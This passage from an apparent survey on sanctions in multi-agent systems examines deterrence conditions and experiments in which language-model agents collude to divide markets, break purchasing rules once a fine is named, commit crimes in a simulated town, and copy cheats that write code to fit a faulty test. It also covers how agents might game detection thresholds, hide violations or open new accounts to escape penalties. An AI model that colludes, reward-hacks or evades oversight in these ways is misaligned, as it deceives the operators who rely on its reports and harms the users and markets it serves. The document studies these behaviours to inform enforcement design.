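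The graph can also let an agent violate repeatedly without penalty. In the companion paper, a first violation leads to a warning, which carries no penalty and later expires. Suppose a warning expires after six compliant rounds. An agent that violates once and then complies for six rounds earns 5,800 over the seven rounds, compared with 5,600 for constant compliance, and can repeat this indefinitely. It profits even if the institution detects every violation. Pierucci and colleagues list such "zero-cost cycles" among the loopholes that designers should test for. One remedy is to keep expired warnings on record, so that the next violation leads directly to a fine.

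### Norms as games

In the examples so far, the gain from violating a norm is fixed, but it can depend on what other agents do. Pierucci and colleagues write that sufficient sanctions make compliance each agent's dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. Their proof shows only that no agent gains by violating while all the others comply, which makes universal compliance a Nash equilibrium.

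The difference matters if violating becomes more profitable as more agents do it. Suppose a violation gains an agent 200 when the others comply but 500 when they violate, because honest sellers lose customers to dishonest ones. If every violation is fined 350, an agent loses 150 by violating when the others comply, but gains 150 when they violate. Universal compliance and universal violation are then both equilibria, so the fine can maintain compliance but may not restore it once violating has spread.

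*Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) studies norms as games of this kind, without sanctions. In its example, two agents share a resource that only one can hold at a time. The holder can keep it or hand it over, and a proposed norm forbids keeping it. Each agent has a ranked list of goals, from possibly getting the resource at some point to always having it. The table shows how many places each agent moves up its list compared with having no norm, with agent 1's result first.

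| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 violates** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents would rather everyone followed the norm than no one did, but each has a reason to break it, because an agent does better by keeping the resource if the other hands it over.

A designer might therefore look for a norm that every agent has reason to follow as long as the others do. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even with two agents. A computer can check a proposed set of forbidden moves quickly, but no known method finds a suitable set quickly in every case. With 40 possible moves, there are about a trillion sets to consider. A norm that passes this test may still fail to prevent the unwanted state, because the test only checks whether the agents have reason to obey it.

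Fines do not fit easily into this model, which ranks an agent's goals. A fine cannot be subtracted from a rise of three places in that ranking, and the deterrence condition multiplies amounts by probabilities. The condition therefore requires more detailed knowledge of the agent's preferences than a ranking provides.

Bulling and Dastani, in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, add sanctions and a description of what the designer wants. They use the same two kinds of rule as the station program. For example, one rule classifies parking without paying as a violation, and another imposes a 50-euro fine for that violation. Each agent has an ordered list of statements about how events might unfold, each with a payoff, and the agent receives the payoff for the first statement that comes true. A fine influences the agent only if it changes which statements come true.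 The norms succeed if the designer's description holds in every Nash equilibrium, for every combination of preferences the designer has listed.

This definition has two weaknesses. Norms that leave the agents with no equilibrium automatically count as successful, because there is no equilibrium in which the description fails. The definition also allows a sanction to make a violation impossible instead of punishing it. In Bulling and Dastani's worked example, two players each show heads or tails, and the designer wants to prevent the state that follows when the coins differ. The sanction rule changes that state, which makes the moves that led to the original state unavailable. By the same definition, a driver without an earlier fine could not park without paying, because the updated system no longer contains a state in which the car is parked, unpaid and unfined. The players comply because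 they cannot do otherwise, so the example provides no evidence about deterrence.

Under standard assumptions, checking whether a given set of norms succeeds and deciding whether any such set exists are both harder than NP-complete problems. They are complete for the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a scale of difficulty with NP at the first level. Bulling and Dastani (2016), in *Norm-based mechanism design*, place their extended framework at the same two levels.

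*Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (Perelli, 2019) starts from systems that may have no equilibrium. In what Perelli calls normative synthesis, a computer constructs a norm that creates a suitable equilibrium or removes the unsuitable ones. The norm switches some of the agents' commands off and on as the system runs. In one example, two agents exchange files through a server that cannot handle both downloads at once. If both upload all the time, each achieves its goal and neither would do better by changing, but the server is overloaded. A norm that disables one agent's upload command in odd rounds and the other's in even rounds prevents the overload.

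That norm would work whatever the agents wanted, because it blocks the harmful combination. Perelli also proves that a norm that can switch off every command can enforce any behaviour the system is capable of, because it can leave each agent only one command at each step. This guarantee comes from regimentation, not sanctions. When a norm can switch off only some commands, the agents' preferences matter again. Finding a norm that creates a suitable equilibrium then takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, and Perelli's method for making every equilibrium suitable takes triply exponential time.

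Each result depends on knowledge of what the agents want:

| Work | What the institution does | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | fines and suspends | the gain from violating and how much later losses matter to the agent |
| Ågotnes and colleagues | forbids moves, with no penalty | each agent's ranked goals |
| Bulling and Dastani | changes facts after a violation | every combination of preferences the agents might have |
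| Perelli | switches commands off | each agent's goal, which a run either meets or fails |

In Bulling and Dastani's work, the designer does not have to know which of the listed preferences the agents actually have, which helps with black-box agents. But the result does not cover a new agent whose preferences are not on the list.

Fornara and Colombetti argue that sanctions can deter agents whose preferences are unknown, as long as the agents can reason about sanctions. An operator can expect a fine to make violation less attractive to any agent that values money, but this does not show whether the fine is large enough. The operator could use market prices to estimate the gain from a violation, or raise the fine until violations become rare, but a new agent with more to gain would make either figure outdated.

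### What sanctions assume about agents

Pierucci and colleagues describe the governance graph as working identically for rule-based systems, learned policies and language models. The procedure is the same for all three, since the Oracle and the Controller use only public records. But its effect on behaviour depends on the agent, as the nearly random agents in Dennis and colleagues' tests showed.

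Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues treat agents as black boxes. They explicitly assume that agents respond to payoffs, constraints and access rights, but not that agents adopt norms. This is an assumption about how agents make decisions, though it requires much less than knowing their design.

An agent can't respond to a sanction without information about it. A language model that starts each session with no memory has no record of yesterday's warning. The companion paper's institution therefore puts a notice in each firm's prompt every round, stating the firm's current standing, any penalties and how to recover. An agent that never receives such a notice, or ignores it, might still learn from its losses if its maker retrains it, but only after it has violated the norm.

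A sanction must also affect something the agent cares about. Bulling and Dastani model agents as insensitive to sanctions when the institution can change only facts that do not appear in those agents' preferences. For example, a fine in an internal currency would not deter an agent that never needs to spend that currency.

How much a penalty deters an agent also depends on how much weight the agent gives to the future. Suppose the only sanction is a suspension for the next five rounds, and the agent could have earned 800 in each round by complying. The agent multiplies the value of a loss by a fixed factor for each round of delay.

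| Factor per round | Loss from suspension, as the agent values it | Detection needed to deter a gain of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,948 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 775 | 26% |
| 0 | 0 | no rate is enough |

The suspension is the same in each case, and the operator cannot determine the factor from the log. An immediate fine avoids this problem, as long as the agent can pay it.

Payoffs may not decide how a language model behaves. Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, gave twelve models instructions that conflicted with their payoffs. In one test a user told the model to act even though waiting had the higher payoff, and in the other to wait even though acting did. Seven models mostly followed both instructions and cited them as their reason. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini resisted both. The tests did not involve fines, but they suggest that some models would break a norm at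 a loss if their owner told them to.

In that case, a fine can still work by deterring the owner. If Alpha pays its agent's fines, Alpha has a reason to change the agent's instructions or buy a different model, even if money doesn't affect the agent's choices. The operator then needs to know less about the agent but more about Alpha, including whether it reviews the fines and how quickly it responds.

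*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) sets out what would count as evidence for deterrence in language models. If deterrence explains compliance, then compliance should rise with the size and likelihood of the penalty and should not depend on how the rule is worded. A rival theory predicts that agents comply more when a recognised authority issues the rule than when the same rule is presented as a calculation of costs. If that theory is right, rewording the rule might increase compliance more than raising the fine.

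These differences limit one of the main claims of Pierucci and colleagues, that a designer can verify a governance graph once, however many agents join later, and then only has to monitor each agent's standing. Part of that verification is checking that sanctions exceed the gains from violating, and those gains depend on the agent. If a newcomer gains 600 a round instead of 200, a fine of 350 does not deter it even if every violation is detected, and a fine of 1,000 requires 60% detection instead of 20%. The earlier verification then no longer applies, even though the graph has not changed.

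### Sanctions that leave nothing to lose

When the detection rate is low, a harsher sanction can give an agent a stronger reason not to commit a first violation, but it can also leave the agent with no reason to stop after that. Suppose the platform permanently expels any agent that makes an unapproved transfer. An agent that has sent one file and expects the operator to find out loses nothing more by sending the other ninety-nine.

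The same happens with a fine that takes all of an agent's profit in every round until the operator restores its standing. The agent keeps nothing whether it violates or complies, so it has a reason to comply only if compliance leads back to normal earnings. If two compliant rounds are enough, it can earn 800 from the third round onwards. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues include ways back to Active so that fined firms do better by ending their collusion than by hiding it.

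Pierucci and colleagues make a related point about the graph with only two standings. Since a small pricing anomaly and systematic manipulation lead to the same suspension, the penalty can be too harsh for cautious agents and too mild for aggressive ones. If suspension costs an agent 4,000 and detection is 20% likely, the expected loss is 800, which deters a small violation that gains 200 but not a large one that gains 5,000. An agent that has decided to risk suspension might as well choose the large violation. Graduated penalties give it a reason to choose the smaller one and not escalate.

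Higher sanctions also make concealment more valuable. At a 57% chance of detection, an agent facing a fine of 350 would pay up to 200 to guarantee that its violation goes undetected, and up to 570 if the fine were 1,000. Some of the extra deterrence may therefore disappear as agents find better ways to hide violations.

### Agents that can start again

Sanctions apply to an account, so an agent that can abandon its account and open another will do so whenever that costs less than the sanction. If the fine is 1,000 and registration costs 50, the agent loses only 50, plus any reputation or balance it leaves behind. Even certain detection would not then deter a violation that gains it 200. The new account also starts as Active, with a clean record and another free warning. An owner with ten accounts can therefore receive ten warnings before paying any fine.

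Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention identity changes as an open challenge, but the two fixed firms in their market cannot leave and return under new names. They also refer to proposals for persistent cryptographic identities. A secret key can prove that two messages come from the same account, but it does not stop the owner from creating a second key. The operator would have to link each account to a company or person that cannot easily be replaced.

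The operator can also require a deposit. If every new agent pays 1,000 on entry and forfeits it for a violation, an agent cannot avoid the loss by leaving, and a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter a gain of 200. But the deposit excludes honest newcomers who cannot afford it, and the operator has to hold it long enough to discover violations.

Suppose Alpha's agent receives a warning and Alpha then switches to another model. If the warning disappeared with the old model, Alpha could clear its record by switching, and the operator might not be able to tell whether it had. Attaching the standing to Alpha's account prevents this, and the operator doesn't need to identify the model, although the new model then starts with a worse standing for something it did not do.

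### Harm that no sanction undoes

Bulling and Dastani describe sanctions as repairing a violated state and returning it to an optimal one. This is possible in their model because the institution can rewrite the facts. Their own parking example shows the limit of the idea, since the driver now owes 50 euros but the car is still parked without payment. Money can often make up for an unpaid parking space. It cannot make Beta's agent forget a secret, and Fornara and Colombetti's compensating payments would not change that either. (Their term "irrecoverable" refers to a violator who has not made the required amends in time, and does not describe the harm.)

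The deterrence condition depends on the violator's gain but not on the victim's loss. Suppose leaking Alpha's file earns an agent 200 and costs Alpha a million. A fine of 1,000 with 20% detection satisfies the condition. But if one agent in a thousand ignores fines or has an owner who misjudges the risk, that agent can still leak the file, and the fine recovers at most a thousandth of the damage. A larger fine might deter more agents, but it cannot recover more than the violator owns.

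Graduated sanctions are especially unsuitable here because, in the graph with four standings, an agent can commit three violations before it is suspended. Pierucci and colleagues recognise this problem in content moderation, where a delayed, graduated response may permit irreversible harm, and suggest rapid intervention with only two standings. Suspending an agent after its first violation can only prevent later ones. To prevent the first, the operator has to block the transfer or require proof of approval beforehand. It can do neither for an email sent outside the platform, so its remaining protection is to keep the file from agents that have no need to read it.

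## Sanctions tested on language-model agents

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether a fine changes what a language-model agent does, using a simulated market that two firms can profitably divide between them.

### Two firms and two products

A language model runs each firm and decides every round how much of products A and B to make, up to 100 units in all. A product's price falls as the firms' combined output of it rises. The models receive the market's recent history and keep notes, but they cannot communicate with each other. Lin, Ojha and colleagues reported in 2024 that models in this setting soon specialised until each firm dominated one product, although nobody had told them to collude.

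Firm 1 makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50. Suppose Firm 2's costs are the reverse, as in the 2024 study. Under competition (the Nash equilibrium of a single round), each firm puts about 64% of its output into its cheaper product, and both products sell for about $63. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product, in the quantity a monopolist would choose, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns about 25% more.

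Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues detect this division with two statistics. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by the mean. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares in a product, which is 0.5 when two firms split it equally and 1 when one firm sells all of it. They express each statistic as an excess over its competitive value, so an excess of 0.5 means 50% above that value. They assign a run to a tier when either excess passes that tier's threshold.

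| Collusion tier | Specialisation excess above | Concentration excess above | Share of a firm's output in its main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | 0 | 0 | over 64% |
| 2, moderate | 0.25 | 0.15 | over 67% |
| 3, strong | 0.75 | 0.50 | over 74% |
| 4, severe | 1.50 | 0.80 | over 84% |

Tier 0 means no excess at all. The last column follows from the costs above if both firms specialise equally. (Tiers 3 and 4 also admit runs that are fairly high on both statistics.)

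### A written ban and an institution with fines

The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the firms simply maximised profit. In the second, each model's prompt contained a ban on collusion, dividing products between firms and restricting output, along with a remark that its decisions might be monitored. In the third, the firms were subject to the governance graph's warnings, fines and suspensions.

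The institution's detector is ordinary code with fixed thresholds. It looks for four patterns:

- firms changing their output sharply in the same direction in a single round;
- firms' outputs staying unusually similar for several rounds;
- high concentration in a product;
- high specialisation within a firm.

The designers aimed for few false alarms and accepted that the detector would miss some collusion early on. After a warning, fines rise from 35% to 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. A firm that improves its conduct for two rounds earns a credit it can use to lower its fine.

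GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two. This made six configurations with 15 runs each, or 90 runs per condition.

| | No governance | Written ban | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Tier 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Tier 2 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Tier 3 | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Tier 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

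The ban made little difference on average, but it had opposite effects on some models. Grok-4 Fast colluded less under the ban (its mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40), while GPT-5 Mini colluded more (its mean tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60). The institution lowered the mean tier in all six configurations, to between 1.53 and 2.07. Even so, 24.4% of runs under the institution ended in tier 3 or above, and no run in any condition was in tier 0.

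### Correction more than prevention

The institution issued at least one warning or sanction in 81 of the 90 runs that included it. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total, or nearly five fines per run. When it acted, its first measure took effect around round 5. If the detector's flags were right, the threat of sanctions kept firms compliant throughout in at most nine runs, and in the others the institution responded to market division that had already begun.

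In principle, the fines were large enough to deter collusion. With the costs above, a 35% fine outweighs the extra profit from dividing the market if it follows at least 56% of the rounds in which a firm colludes. The firms may not have been able to work this out. In the sample notices that the paper reproduces, a firm under review is told that violations "may result in financial penalties", but it learns the rate only once it is paying, so before then it has little basis for comparing the fine with the profit it can see.

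The sanctions also did not correct every firm. A notice from round 25 lists a GPT-5 Mini firm that was penalised at 100% of its profits and had no compliant rounds. The institution refused 244 requests to suspend firms because the firms had not coordinated for enough rounds in a row. This requirement limits the damage from a mistaken verdict but leaves persistent offenders in the market.

A regulator might accept five rounds of high prices if competition follows, but the operator of Alpha and Beta's platform could not accept five leaked files, even if the leaks then stopped.

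### What the Cournot result does not establish

Two of the detector's four patterns use the same statistics as the collusion tiers, so the institution punished firms for what the researchers then measured. Firms could therefore improve their score without competing harder. For example, both firms could keep the competitive 64:36 split but cut all output by 18%. The price would rise from $63 to the monopoly price of $70, and each firm would earn nearly 10% more. The written ban forbids this, but the run would still count as tier 0 because specialisation and concentration would stay at their competitive values.

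Nothing suggests that the firms did this, and their total profits were 16% lower under the institution than without governance. But fines also reduce profits, so the fall does not show how much competition returned, and market prices would be a better check.

The institution's standard for recovery is also looser than the tiers. It requires a concentration of 0.65 or less, which two equally specialised firms can meet with 77% of each firm's output in one product, a level already in tier 3. Unless they failed the specialisation test, such firms could regain their standing while still dividing the market.

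The ban and the institution differ in more than enforcement. The ban is a fixed text, while the institution's notices also count a firm's compliant rounds and advise it to "diversify across commodities". A model that followed that advice would score better even if there were no fines. The researchers also tuned the institution in preliminary runs, keeping the settings that reduced severe market division, and then fixed it before the final runs. They describe no similar search for a better-worded ban. The experiment supports the institution as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the fines.

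Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and firms entering or leaving. They warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and call for tests with three or more firms, open communication and a wider range of models. A firm in this market can choose only two numbers, so it has far fewer ways to get round a rule than an agent with a computer and an email account.

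Current models may lack the skill to game a threshold. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested language-model sellers whose reputation fell when buyers complained too often. One seller was instructed to lie only as much as the rule tolerated, but it misjudged the limit, lied far more and lost its reputation. A rule that punished only when complaints crossed a threshold worked worse than one that penalized every excess complaint, because it let the seller profit between penalties.

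### Warnings and penalties tested separately

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, changed the prompt and the payoffs separately. Two agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. The collusion index is 0 when they charge the competitive price and 1 when they charge the monopoly price. When the prompt stressed profitability, the index averaged 0.569, and all seven runs ended above the competitive price.

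Telling the agents in the prompt that the market was monitored lowered the index to 0.242, but six of the seven runs stayed above the competitive price. In another condition, Garra left the prompt unchanged and deducted a penalty from each firm's profit. The penalty was the estimated chance of detection multiplied by the firm's accumulated overcharging, so it grew as high prices persisted. The agents weren't told about the penalty and saw only that high prices earned less than before. The index fell to 0.080, with three of the seven runs above the competitive price. In the last 50 rounds, the penalty averaged less than 5% of profit. A search of the agents' notes found no clear sign that they knew of a regulator.

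This is evidence that payoffs alone can change a model's behaviour, although it comes from one model and seven runs per condition. Such a penalty also needs repetition to work. These agents had hundreds of rounds in which to notice the lower profits, whereas an agent that leaks one file has no series of results to learn from. The agents also did not know the rule, so they were not obeying it, and the penalty worked more like a tax on high prices.

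*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested a smaller model in a similar pricing game and found that it responded differently. Profit was measured on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

| | No intervention | Notice of monitoring | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garra: collusion index, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
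| *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*: excess profit, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

For the smaller model, fines from a "warden" agent achieved less than the notice. Results varied so much between runs that the fines may have had no effect. Telling this model to avoid collusion backfired, as its average price rose almost to the monopoly level while its profits fell.

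But a ban in the prompt sometimes works. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction not to collude pushed prices below the competitive level, almost down to cost. Abdullah X's detailed prompt rule stopped every forbidden transfer in the file experiment. The results of bans have ranged from full compliance to more collusion, depending on the model and the wording, so an operator who controls neither cannot rely on them.

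### When a fine becomes a price

Stating a fine for breaking a rule can reduce compliance. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. A new regulation required large purchases to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When given only the rule, with no fine stated, eleven of the twelve models chose a certified supplier in at least 96% of trials.

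The experimenters then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same amount that breaking the rule would save. This made breaking the rule cheaper on average, and compliance fell in seven models.

| Model | Rule alone | Rule with small, unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% |
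| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% |

The other five stayed at 100%. Gneezy and Rustichini had found the same effect in parents in 2000. When day-care centres introduced a fine for late collection, more parents came late, because the fine had turned an obligation into a service they could buy.

A large fine did not reliably restore compliance either. When the prompt called the regulation optional but said that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier in only 18% of trials, even though paying for certification was then the cheaper option. The models made a single choice and never paid anything, so the experiment tests only the effect of announcing a fine. Announcing a weak sanction may be worse for an operator than announcing none, because some agents would have obeyed the rule without one.

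### Punishment among equals

In these experiments a central authority imposes the penalty. Agents can also punish one another, as people do in public goods games. In the usual version, each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put in a common pot. Each player gets back 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot, so a contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. In human groups, contributions usually decline over time. If players can spend one token to take three away from another player, contributions in the last round are about twelve tokens higher than without punishment.

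*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) repeated this with six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5. At every size, allowing punishment slightly lowered final contributions, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Three of the models tended to punish the players who had given most, although the punishment is meant to discourage low contributions. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, punished low contributors more, but its contributions did not rise either. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference. The models are small and old by current standards, and the software sometimes read an unclear answer as no punishment, so the results are weak evidence about stronger agents.

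In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had each of seven copies of a model choose between two groups in each of 15 rounds. Members of one group could reward and punish one another, while the other group had no sanctions.

| Model | Rounds in the sanctioning group | Mean contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 |
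| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 |

The o1 models, which reason at length before answering, often stayed out of the sanctioning group and contributed little. This matters for platforms that agents can leave, because the agents that stand to lose most from sanctions have the most reason to leave. Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o joined and cooperated, but they hardly ever punished anyone. They gave at most 6 punishment tokens for every 100 reward tokens, compared with 166 in the human experiment on which the test was based. Their cooperation is weak evidence that punishment works on them, because they may cooperate even without it.

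### An offender who ignored every sanction

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared sanctions with blocking in a simulated town. Ten agents, all running a Grok model, could work, vote and trade, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. Crime brought influence or money. Agents could report crimes at a police station, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction. In one version, reports succeeded about as often as real ones do in Australia. In another, a signed record of every action proved every accurate report. In a third, software blocked the crimes. Each version ran five times for three simulated days.

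| | Crimes by all agents | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Sanctions, certain proof | 260 | 9 |
| Crimes blocked | 0 | 0 |

Total crime was higher with sanctions than without, mainly because of one agent, Anchor. Anchor had a profile instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. After proven reports, offenders also attacked the agents who had reported them, 61 times in all. Among the other nine agents, crime fell as proof became more certain, as deterrence theory predicts. With so few runs and such large differences between them, that decline is only suggestive.

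Agents reported only 11 of the 260 crimes in that version, so punishment was uncertain even though proof was guaranteed. A later study let agents file reports from anywhere. In that study, 92% of reports led to proof under the signed record, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. The typical sanctioned agent still committed its next crime one simulated hour after the sanction. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions.

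Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested software they had designed, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run. They also chose a Grok model because it had behaved worst in an earlier simulation. Neither fact weakens the lesson from Anchor that a single agent that does not respond to sanctions can commit most of the violations.

Sanctions also depend on an honest institution. In the last study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the town's records. When that organisation cheated, it allowed 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its own false reports. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes or false convictions.

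### Cheating that survives rejection

Punishing an agent may not stop others from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one wrong test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report the problem if they could not complete the task. Most of the 17 experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone.

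Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too. The automatic check had missed the violation, and the agents then treated its approval as permission. A missed violation can therefore lead other agents to cheat, besides going unpunished itself.

Vaid next changed only the cheat's label. When the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 96% of agents copied it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% still did. In a different experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated anyway.

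Telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised cheating to between 33% and 44%, even when they had seen no cheat, so that range, rather than 7%, is the right baseline for these figures. Against it, 68% still indicates that a punished cheat spreads, but 34% does not, and the reviewer experiment had no group with an empty record to settle the point. No one threatened the readers with a penalty of their own, so the audit line tests only whether seeing a teammate punished puts agents off, which is one part of deterrence.

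One likely reason agents copied the rejected cheat is that honest code failed and the record contained a working example of how to pass. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and the record carried no labels. One planted cheater was enough to start the spread, and the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. On the next problem, though, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

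Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no warning, compared with 12 after one warning in the team's chat and 2 after two warnings. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Models again differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

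These results suggest a risk in the public log of a governance graph. Publishing each agent's standing and penalties shows other agents that the institution enforces its rules, but publishing a violation in full may teach them how to commit it. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops them from spreading. Until someone runs that test, a prudent operator would publish the verdict and penalty but hide the working method from other agents.

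## Whether enforcement restricts agents too much

When an agent like Anchor keeps offending after every sanction, the platform operator could block whatever the platform is able to block. An old objection in multi-agent research is that institutions which do this restrict agents too much. In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin, Hübner and Boissier argue that institutional enforcement usually prevents violations outright and so limits agents' autonomy, and that a central authority becomes impractical in large, highly distributed systems. Haynes, Luck and colleagues, in *Engineering the emergence of norms*, add that rigid control can make a system less useful, because its agents may have to solve problems the designer did not foresee, perhaps with abilities the designer never imagined. *Governing Governance* (2017) leaves blocking out of its study of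 norms, partly because blocking is not always in the interests of the agents or the system.

### What a block takes away

Blocking limits autonomy by definition, since autonomy includes the freedom to decide whether to comply. How much it restricts an agent depends on what other ways the agent has to reach its goal. In Abdullah X's file experiment, the models usually reached the goal by a permitted route after the guard stopped them. Yu and colleagues' gate was much more restrictive in team chat, where it prevented agents from completing most of their tasks.

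The claim that institutions usually block violations is about existing software, and the examples are mixed. AMELI blocks every violation, S-MOISE+ allows violations, and the station program's language supports both approaches. Yan and her co-authors themselves separate who enforces a norm from whether the enforcer prevents violations or responds to them. Their survey also finds that most designs for norm-aware agents prevent violations, for instance by removing forbidden actions before the agent chooses. An agent can therefore lose the choice to disobey even without an institution.

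The worry about unforeseen solutions is harder to answer. An institution that refuses everything its policy does not expressly permit will block a new, harmless solution until somebody adds it to the policy. Allowing everything the policy does not expressly forbid avoids that delay, but it also lets through harmful actions that nobody foresaw. No default lets through only the harmless unforeseen actions, so refusing by default makes sense for actions whose harm is irreversible, and allowing by default for actions the institution can undo.

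Designers can restrict agents less by forbidding the unwanted state instead of particular actions. A rule such as "Beta must not have the file without approval" allows every other way of getting the work done, including ways the designer has not imagined. But the guard then needs a complete map of what agents can do, as it did for the robot in the corridor.

### Whether the authority has to be central

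A central authority can be a single rulebook or a single computer that checks every action, but only the computer becomes a bottleneck. AMELI gives each agent its own governor, and Testerink's monitors each watch one stretch of road, so both systems share norms but distribute the checking. Yan (2026), in *A Normative Model to Adapt the Regulation Management of MAS*, suggests changing how regulation is managed while the system runs. If regulation becomes a bottleneck in an assembly process, the system can simplify the procedure or hand regulation over to the agents that do the assembling.

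Spreading the checks works well when each check needs only local information. For example, the platform can run a thousand copies of the program that looks up whether a file has approval. A limit on total use is harder to check this way because every copy would first have to consult a shared record, which takes time. The objection to central authority is therefore strongest for norms about totals and combinations, in systems too large or too fast to keep one record.

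### Sanctions instead of blocks

An institution can punish violations instead of blocking them. The station, for example, could fine passengers who board without a ticket. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe sanctions as a way to control agents without limiting their autonomy. They propose a mechanism that changes the sanctions as the system runs, because designers cannot predict which norms will work in every situation. On this view, the objection applies to regimentation but not to institutions in general.

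But a heavy enough fine leaves the passenger little real choice. *Nu-BDI*, by Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, describes an agent design that can be used to calculate how heavy the fine must be. The agent scores each plan by its usefulness, adds any benefit from obeying norms, subtracts the penalties for breaking them and picks the plan with the highest score. Suppose a journey is worth 50 to a passenger, a ticket costs 10, and the station catches everyone who travels without one.

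| Ticket machine | Response to riding without a ticket | Buy and ride | Ride without a ticket | Stay at home | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | fine of 25 | 40 | 25 | 0 | buy |
| broken | fine of 25 | impossible | 25 | 0 | ride and pay the fine |
| works | fine of 100 | 40 | −50 | 0 | buy |
| broken | fine of 100 | impossible | −50 | 0 | stay at home |
| works | boarding blocked | 40 | impossible | 0 | buy |
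| broken | boarding blocked | impossible | impossible | 0 | stay at home |

A fine of 100 produces the same behaviour as the block in both situations. A fine between 10 and 50 makes the passenger buy a ticket when that is possible and still lets them travel when it is not. Meneguzzi and colleagues want agents to have this option for tasks that an agent cannot complete without violating a norm. (Whether such a violation is justified is a separate matter, as is the deliberate disobedience that Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, examine.)

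The rejoinder therefore holds for fines above 50 but not for lower ones. However, these limits apply to only one passenger. Under a fine of 60, a passenger whose journey is worth 200 still has a choice, but one whose journey is worth 50 does not. An operator who knows nothing about an agent's preferences cannot tell whether a given fine works as a price, a deterrent or a block.

Some sanctions also remove more options than a block would. Expulsion, for example, takes away all of an agent's actions rather than just one. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, uses a milder measure, quarantine, for malfunctioning agents. A quarantined agent's votes count for less and its contributions go to a low-priority review queue, but the episode does not count towards heavier sanctions. If the operator does not repair the agent within a set period,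 the ordinary sanctions apply.

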